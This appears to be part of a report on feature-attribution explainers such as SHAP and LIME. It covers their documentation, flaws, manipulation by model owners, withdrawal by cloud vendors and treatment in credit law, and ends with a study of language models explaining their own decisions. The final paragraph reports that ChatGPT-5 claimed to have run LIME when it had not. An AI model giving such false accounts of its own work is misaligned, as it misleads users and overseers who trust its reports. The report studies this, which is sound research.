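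For images, the dashboard offers SHAP, Integrated Gradients, XRAI, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM. It also has D-RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records how an object detector's score changes.

### What the documentation tells users

A developer who has never read the research may still read the manual. The main explanatory pages for five of the tools differ a lot in what they warn about:

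| Documentation | Attributions can't prove fairness | The baseline can change the result | Manipulation | Conflict between explainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Yes | Yes | One sentence | No |
| Microsoft's interpretability page | No | No | No | No |
| Amazon's page on Shapley values | No | No | No | No |
| SHAP's README | No | No | No | No |
| Captum's method descriptions | No | No | No | No |

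**Google** has been the most candid of the five. At launch, Google Cloud acknowledged that its explanations show patterns the model found, which may not be real relationships. It also published a 27-page whitepaper on methods and appropriate uses, according to AI Business' *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit*. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* still linked to that whitepaper in September 2025, but the August 2026 version doesn't.

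Google Cloud still warns customers that they can't tell from attributions alone whether a model is fair, unbiased or of good quality, and that they should also examine the training data and evaluation metrics. It adds that attributions may change "dramatically" when a customer makes the approximation more precise, and significantly when the customer switches baselines.

Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* recommends using attributions to recognise bias, but later repeats that they can't show whether a model is fair. Both can be true if a suspicious attribution only prompts a closer look and a clean one is never taken to mean the model is fair, though Google doesn't say this.

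Google makes too strong a claim when it tells customers that an attribution shows whether the model is using a feature. Model A in the previous section used its only feature, yet Google's own methods would give that feature an attribution of zero.

Google Cloud mentions manipulation in only one sentence, on the introductory page, which warns that attributions are open to adversarial attacks similar to those on predictions. An adversarial attack on a prediction is usually a tiny change to an input that makes the model err. So the warning seems to be about doctored inputs, and a customer probably wouldn't guess from it that a model's owner can build the model to deceive the explainer.

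**Microsoft.** In March 2026, Microsoft still called SHAP "a reliable and interpretable technique" for understanding how a model makes decisions. Its reasons for using its explainers included completing a regulatory audit, building users' trust and checking whether a model relies on sensitive features. The evidence is weakest for these uses. An auditor who can only query a lender's model is in the situation that Slack and colleagues studied.

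Microsoft also said that Guided Backprop highlights the most important features in an image. It did not mention that the method's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

**Amazon.** AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* raises the problem of correlated features and suggests that Shapley values deal with it by considering every combination of features. This is only partly right. Considering every combination keeps two correlated features from both looking useless when either can stand in for the other, but KernelSHAP normally ignores correlations when it fills in missing features, so they are still a concern.

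**SHAP.** An older README on PyPI described SHAP as the "only possible" method of its kind that was consistent and locally accurate. The maintainers have since commented out that sentence, though it was still in the file's source in May 2026. The current text more modestly calls SHAP a game-theoretic approach to explaining any model's output. It also states that some of the package's methods assume independent features.

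One of the README's neural network examples draws 100 random training images as background data. Hwang and colleagues found that a different draw of that size can change the answer, but the README has no warning about this.

### A zero in Captum's own example

Captum's introduction on PyPI contains a small network that shows why such claims matter. According to PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, an attribution of zero means that the feature made no contribution. The same page then applies several explainers to a network with three input features. When no input is negative, the output being explained works out as

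$$f(x) = 1 - 2\max(0,\; x_3 - x_1) - (2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3)$$

For the second of its two inputs, roughly (0.69, 0.07, 0.87), two of the explainers return these attributions:

| Explainer | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | −0.22 | −5.20 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.39 | −0.28 | −4.69 |

Integrated Gradients gives x₁ an attribution of exactly zero, but the network does use x₁. While x₁ is smaller than x₃, the first bracket adds 2x₁ to the output and the second subtracts 2x₁, so the two effects cancel. Once x₁ is larger than x₃, the first bracket stays at zero and only the subtraction is left. Raising x₁ from 0.69 to 1.2 would lower the output by about 0.67.

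GradientSHAP adds random noise to the input and averages the gradients at a few points between the noisy copies and the baselines. At least one of its four points fell where x₁ was larger than x₃, so x₁ got a negative attribution and moved from last place to second. The page shows both results with no comment on the conflict.

Captum gives users some ways to check an explanation. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* describes a sensitivity measure, which tests how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and an infidelity measure, which compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change when someone alters the input.

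Neither measure can settle every disagreement. In the earlier model 3a + b, raising b by 1 raises the output by 1. The slopes (3, 1) predict this correctly, while the contributions (3, 5) predict a rise of 5 unless the user rescales them first. Infidelity would therefore give the slopes a better score, even if the user wanted contributions. It also depends on the model's outputs for altered inputs, and a model can be built to detect such inputs and return misleading outputs for them.

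The Captum team knew some of the research. Captum's introduction cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but only as the source for a way of averaging noisy attributions, and its description of Guided Backprop doesn't mention the result of the randomisation test. The library's paper, *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, does warn that the quality of many methods depends on a baseline that users must choose carefully. Facebook AI's *New Captum version features more ways to build AI responsibly* (2021) also advertised robustness tools, including adversarial attacks, but these look for weaknesses in a model's predictions and wouldn't reveal a manipulated explanation.

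### Google and Amazon step back

Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on March 16, 2026, and stopped adding features to it. Google plans to shut the service down on March 16, 2027, and suggests open-source libraries such as SHAP and LIME as alternatives.

Amazon's change is milder. According to *Clarify availability change*, AWS closed Clarify to new customers from July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS will keep working on security and availability but plans no new features. AWS directs users to the SHAP library, which it calls the engine that Clarify uses.

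Neither company gave a reason, and neither notice mentions manipulation, disagreement or the research on them. Reading the withdrawals as a response to that research would be a mistake. Google recommends SHAP, which it would be unlikely to do if it had lost confidence in Shapley values.

Google also retires cloud features often. It deprecated two parts of its Vertex AI Feature Store a month earlier and had already closed several older machine-learning services. By May 2026 it was moving Vertex AI into a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Improve explanations for AutoML image classification*. Google may have ended the explanation service as part of a routine cleanup, though it hasn't confirmed that either.

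Amazon's instructions treat Clarify's two functions separately. For bias, AWS points out that the measures are standard formulas that customers can calculate with common free software. One of them, which takes only a few lines of code, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. For the lender in the earlier example, which accepted every white applicant and no Black ones, that difference is 1.0, the largest possible value.

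AWS tells customers who want explanations to install SHAP, and provides a sample notebook that runs SHAP in the customer's own account. AWS's managed alternative, Bedrock Evaluations, is for generative AI, and AWS states that this service doesn't replace bias detection or explanations for ordinary predictive models.

Google's customers lose more, because neither SHAP nor LIME returns similar training examples and the notice doesn't suggest another tool that does. Customers who follow Google's advice also no longer see its warnings about fairness and baselines, since SHAP's README has no equivalent warnings.

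Moving from Clarify to the SHAP library can change a customer's explanations even if the model stays the same. Clarify uses KernelSHAP, but the first example in SHAP's README uses TreeSHAP. A lender with a tree model could copy that example and unknowingly switch to a different definition of a missing feature, which changes the attributions whenever features are correlated.

The baseline can change too. Google measures attributions from a baseline the customer specifies, and its own example uses a median. SHAP usually averages over background records. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000, and a lender's customers have a median income of $45,000 and a mean of $60,000. In a linear model that favours high incomes, the applicant's income counts in their favour if the baseline is the median but against them if it is the mean.

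## Why companies and regulators kept using them

In 2021, the year after Slack and colleagues showed how to fool KernelSHAP, the engineers who built Amazon's Clarify published their reasons for choosing it. Evidence about the motives of regulators and most other companies comes from interviews, surveys and legal texts.

### What Amazon wanted from an explainer

Hardt and colleagues set three aims for the service after talking to customers. It had to work across industries, tasks and types of model, be usable with little or no code by people who were not experts in machine learning, and handle very large models and datasets. Customers who tried the early prototypes asked most for ease of use and speed. None of the three aims concerned whether the explanations were correct or whether someone could manipulate them.

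The engineers give four reasons for choosing KernelSHAP:

- It can explain any model that returns a score.
- It needs no access to the model's internals, so Amazon could build it on the system that already ran its customers' models.
- It has the theoretical properties of Shapley values.
- It did well in benchmarks against related methods such as LIME.

The first two reasons are about convenience. The third is weaker than it sounds because the proof behind those properties doesn't determine what a "missing" feature means. Only the fourth is about the quality of the explanations, and it takes up half a sentence in the paper.

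Amazon accepted a slower method in return for this flexibility. Explaining 100,000 credit records took more than 13 hours on the smallest setup, although it cost only $6.43. Splitting the work across more machines cut the time to a little over three hours.

In Clarify's first few months, 64% of its jobs calculated attributions and 36% calculated bias measures. The 64% figure may overstate demand for explanations, because 54% of the attribution jobs came from Autopilot, an Amazon service that builds models automatically and configures Clarify for the customer. Many customers may therefore have received SHAP values without choosing SHAP.

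The paper's lessons from practice are about file formats, computing resources and usability. The engineers decided that they could not rely on documentation and had to let people try the service without it. This makes sense for menus and settings, but it also implies that few customers would see a warning in the manual. The paper doesn't discuss manipulation, and it mentions growing concern about people trusting explanations too much in only one sentence of its literature review.

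Two customer stories about Clarify suggest why manipulation may have seemed unlikely. The British lender Zopa used Clarify on a fraud-detection model and showed its underwriters which features had contributed most to each high fraud score. The German football league used it to find out why a model had given one shot by Jadon Sancho a higher chance of scoring than usual. Both organisations were explaining their own models and had no reason to deceive themselves.

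### Who reads the explanations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explainers, and the other 30 described how their organisations had used them. Feature attributions were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution.

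In five of the eight deployments the paper lists, the explanations went to engineers checking their own models. In the others, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went directly to the people the models judged.

One company that analyses drivers' facial expressions found this kind of checking useful. Attribution maps showed that its model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Nobody had tried to hide this flaw, and the maps exposed it much as LIME's explanations exposed the flaw in the husky classifier.

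The manipulation results hardly matter to engineers like these. They have no motive to build a model that detects an explainer's probes, and they can inspect the model's code, training data and weights if an explanation looks odd. An engineer who read about the 2020 attack could reasonably keep using SHAP for debugging.

Even when nobody is manipulating the explainer, its rankings can be unstable and users can misread its attributions. Organisations were unlikely to discover either problem from the way they judged explanations. In three of the eight deployments, including the one for loans, they tested for completeness, which SHAP satisfies by design even when it misleads the user.

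Many organisations also judged explanations against their own experts' opinions, which they treated as correct. One company that explains credit models for financial institutions preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations didn't match human intuition. Judging explanations this way is risky, because an odd explanation may reveal a bad model.

Internal and external uses also overlap. At that same company's clients, risk analysts review the Shapley values before a model goes live, and customer-support staff can use them to tell people what went into a decision. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an applicant learning that age accounted for 55% of the decision. In many financial firms, data scientists must also get internal risk and legal teams to approve every model. The reviewers' job is to find reasons to refuse, so even an internal audit can involve opposing interests.

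Vendors have encouraged companies to use explainers for more than debugging. AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot* also recommends SHAP explanations for "auditing and meeting regulatory requirements." An auditor using these explanations, unlike someone debugging the model, cannot safely assume that the model's owner is honest.

Executives at some organisations wanted explanations because they had published principles for responsible AI, and one research scientist reported that senior managers had strongly promoted the idea. Sometimes providing an explanation became a formality, which left little reason to replace SHAP with a method that is harder to fool.

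These interviews are a reasonable guide to practice around 2020, but not a representative survey. Most of the interviewed organisations that had deployed explainers belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that promotes good practice. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led the interviews with non-users.

### Trust in a popular tool

Even honest users have to notice when something is wrong. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists do. The researchers gave 11 people at a large technology company a census dataset, a model that predicted income, and either SHAP or Microsoft's InterpretML, which provides a model that users can read directly. They had planted several common faults in the data and asked questions designed to expose them.

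| Planted fault or weakness | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 |
| A handful of errors was too little to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages had been replaced by the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours had been sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

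The researchers had replaced ages only for high earners, so the predicted income jumped at exactly 38, which should have made the change easy to spot. One participant saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another decided that SHAP, as a publicly available tool, "must be doing something right". That participant treated SHAP's popularity as a reason to trust it, which could help explain why people keep using it.

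Eleven people are too few to show how common this is, so the researchers also surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

The participants who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and rated the model about as ready for use. Across the whole survey, roughly two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

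The survey probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, since participants couldn't explore the data and faced no consequences if a bad model was deployed. Still, someone who accepts a chart with the wrong labels is unlikely to notice sampling noise or a hidden branch, let alone demand that a toolkit's developers fix them. This may partly explain why years of critical research put so little pressure on those developers, although Kaur and colleagues didn't study this.

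### What the law requires

Companies often say they need explanations because of regulation. The main American and European rules do create a need for lenders to give reasons for their decisions, but they leave lenders a lot of freedom in how to find those reasons.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it has to contain | Is SHAP or LIME required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, on credit | A refused applicant | The specific main reasons for the refusal | No |
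| US model-risk guidance of 2026 | The bank's own reviewers and its supervisors | Nothing fixed; the guidance sets out non-binding principles | No |
| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | A person subject to certain automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by certain high-risk decisions | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |

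When a US lender refuses credit, Regulation B requires the reasons it gives to describe factors it actually considered. This could be a problem for conditional SHAP, which can assign importance to features that the model never uses.

The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways for a lender using a scoring system to choose which factors to report. The lender may report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. It may also use any other method that gives similar results. For a scorecard that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants is the same calculation as interventional SHAP with all applicants as the background data.

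The two options can give different reasons for the same refusal:

| | Points for debt | Points for income |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 50 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 45 | 40 |

Credit law already involved the choice of baseline that SHAP's users disagree about, and its commentary lets the lender choose. Suppose a rejected applicant is 10 points below the average for all applicants on debt and 15 below on income. Income is then the main reason for the rejection. If the lender instead uses the average for applicants who only just passed, the gaps are 25 points on debt and 5 on income, so the main reason is debt.

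American regulators have expressed some doubt about post-hoc methods. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complicated model does not excuse them from giving specific reasons for denying credit. In a footnote, the bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The bureau has changed much of its guidance since then, so the footnote is a poor guide to what the bureau would enforce in 2026.

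The financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted explainers partly to satisfy SR 11-7, the model-risk guidance that the US Federal Reserve issued in 2011. That pressure eased in April 2026, when three agencies replaced the guidance. The OCC, which regulates national banks, states in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG (2026) adds that regulators can still criticize a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

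The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, but it still covers the conventional models that most lenders explain with SHAP. Domino, a software vendor, describes interpretability analysis as one of the recognised ways to check a model's design. The guidance doesn't mention SHAP, LIME or any other explainer, but it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical theory to turn data into estimates. KernelSHAP arguably fits that definition, in which case a bank should test its explainer as well as the model it explains.

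The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also warns that even a sound model carries high risk if a bank misuses it. A bank could apply the same caution to SHAP, because a reviewer can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct calculation.

The Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors around the world, gave a more direct warning in September 2025. Its paper on AI explanations in finance cautioned that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate or unstable, but banks do not have to follow its advice.

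*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* reviewed the EU's GDPR as it stood in 2022 and found no general right to an explanation. The regulation does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A recital, which helps to interpret the law but isn't binding, mentions a right to an explanation. The paper predicted that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what these provisions meant.

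In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled part of the question of what companies must explain about automated decisions. The case concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract because of an automated credit score. The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result.

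That last suggestion is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a list of attributions. When Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP on neural networks, it did little better than guessing on a similar question. A company that sends a refused customer only SHAP values would therefore be using a poor method for answering the question the court had in mind.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring, contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, but the article doesn't specify how to produce it.

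These rules explain why companies wanted a method that gives a short list of reasons for any decision by any model. SHAP does that conveniently, but the rules don't fully explain why companies chose it. Regulators have mostly left the choice of method open.

### When the explainer works for the other side

The strongest objection to this arrangement is in the same 2022 paper, where Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. In cooperative uses, such as debugging or scientific research, everybody wants the most informative explanation. In adversarial uses, such as explaining a refused loan, the bank provides the explanation and the applicant may use it to challenge the bank. The bank therefore has good reason to prefer an explanation that nobody can contest.

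It doesn't need to cheat to get one. It can choose the explainer, the explainer's settings, the background data and, within limits, the model itself. The researchers show how much room this leaves:

- On German Credit, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.
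- On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each.

In a fourth example, they trained one model to recognise breast cancer and another of the same type on random labels. The first model was 96% accurate and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. These examples are illustrations on small public datasets, and the researchers judged the explanations in the last one by looking at charts.

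The paper also questions whether explanations build trust. People learn to trust an expert over many conversations, and a false explanation would eventually damage the expert's reputation. But an applicant refused by a bank usually gets a single letter, and the bank may never hear from them again.

According to the paper, an independent examiner doesn't solve the problem. To check that the explanations have anything to do with the decisions, the examiner must be able to run the model on chosen inputs. An examiner with that access can measure discrimination directly, using their own data, without the bank's explanations.

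This argument is convincing for discrimination, which a comparison of outcomes can reveal. It is less convincing for an individual applicant, who can't run the bank's model and can't learn from a table of refusal rates why they were refused or what would change the result. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that direct tests can answer every legal question.

A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the explainer, its settings and its baseline in advance. The American commentary on credit scores already does this in part. But the bank would still choose its model, and the diabetes example shows that this choice alone can change the explanation.

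Cryptography offers another partial answer. In 2025, Chhavi Yadav and colleagues responded to the 2022 argument with a system called *ExpProof*. A bank commits to a model and then proves, without revealing the model, that it calculated a LIME explanation from it by an agreed procedure. This would stop the bank from inventing an explanation or secretly switching models. It would not be enough against a model that detects probes, because LIME can follow the agreed procedure and still describe the innocuous branch.

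An advantage of counterfactual explanations is that applicants can sometimes test them. If a bank says that an extra $5,000 of income would have led to approval, the applicant can reapply after their income rises by that amount. The bank can still choose which of many possible counterfactuals to mention, but it can't as easily give a false one.

### Replacing the model instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She pointed out that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for such decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

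Her argument depends on readable models being accurate enough, which they often are on tabular data. For the Florida defendants, a list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, the commercial risk score. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the readable model was 90.7% accurate and the boosted trees were 90.4% accurate. A 2025 comparison by Sven Kruschel and colleagues across 20 tabular datasets found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

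These results weaken one common defence of opaque credit models, since credit data usually come in tables. They don't carry over to photographs or long texts, where one pixel or word has little meaning on its own.

A company that already has a working model may still not want to switch to a readable one. Customers of Amazon's SageMaker Clarify could get explanations without changing their deployed models. A bank that replaced its model would have to build a new one, test it and take it through internal audit. Companies may also want to keep their models secret. Bordt and colleagues list as an advantage of post-hoc methods that a company can use them without disclosing its model, whereas a readable model is easier for competitors to copy.

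Some companies have found a compromise. The firm that analyses drivers' faces uses neural networks to recognise separate signs, such as closed eyes and yawning, and combines these in a simple model that predicts drowsiness. Its engineers can understand the final step, but not how the networks recognise a yawn.

People don't always read readable models carefully either. In the survey, people who used the readable model understood its charts better than people who used SHAP and found the work less demanding. But the participant who accepted the strange jump at age 38 was looking at the readable model. The comparison also calls for some caution because most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes InterpretML. According to the 2022 paper, readable models should be harder to abuse, but no known research had tested this.

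### Asking a language model for its reasons

Nobody has an interpretable model that can replace a large language model, but users can ask a language model to explain its own answers. Asking takes almost no effort, so it could make LIME and SHAP unnecessary if the explanations were accurate.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on a common business task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as two listings of one camera. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets. Each model gave its decision, a score for every feature, and a change to the records that should reverse the decision. The researchers compared these self-explanations with explanations from post-hoc methods, including Lemon, a version of LIME for record matching.

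To test the scores, they removed an explanation's highest-ranked features a few at a time and measured how quickly the model's decisions got worse. They summarised this as a number that is lower when those features matter.

| | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Removal test on whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Removal test on single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | below 0.1 |
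| Suggested changes to whole fields that reversed the decision | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The self-explanations also changed when the researchers reworded the request. Claude's and Llama's rankings often agreed only weakly from one wording to the next, and ChatGPT-5's agreed moderately.

With two of the three prompts, Claude's self-explanations also did far worse on the removal test when its decision was wrong than when it was right. A user trying to find out why the model made a mistake would therefore get the least reliable explanation. The post-hoc methods did about equally well whether the decision was right or wrong.

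The comparison somewhat favours the post-hoc methods. Lemon finds important features by removing or replacing them and watching the output, which is close to what the test measures. CERTA, which scored 100% in the last row, keeps changing a record until the decision flips, so its suggestions could hardly fail. The language models' explanations were guesses, made without any such experiments. Even so, anyone who wants to know which features affect the decision is better off with a method that tries changing them.

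The better explanations require many calls to the language model, one for each probe. Teofili and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in a method called Ellmer. It asks the model for its most important features in three different ways, keeps those that come up most often, and runs the post-hoc method on only those features. The resulting explanations were nearly as good as those from the full post-hoc methods. The paper's abstract reports an up to tenfold reduction in computation, while its results section reports a ten- to hundredfold reduction.

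The researchers also asked each model 20 times how it had worked out its scores. Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run LIME. Llama gave a different method from one record to the next. ChatGPT-5 most often replied that it had run LIME, and it quoted the correct formula for weighting the probes, though it had not sent any. Several of its replies also described the scores as "illustrative placeholders".
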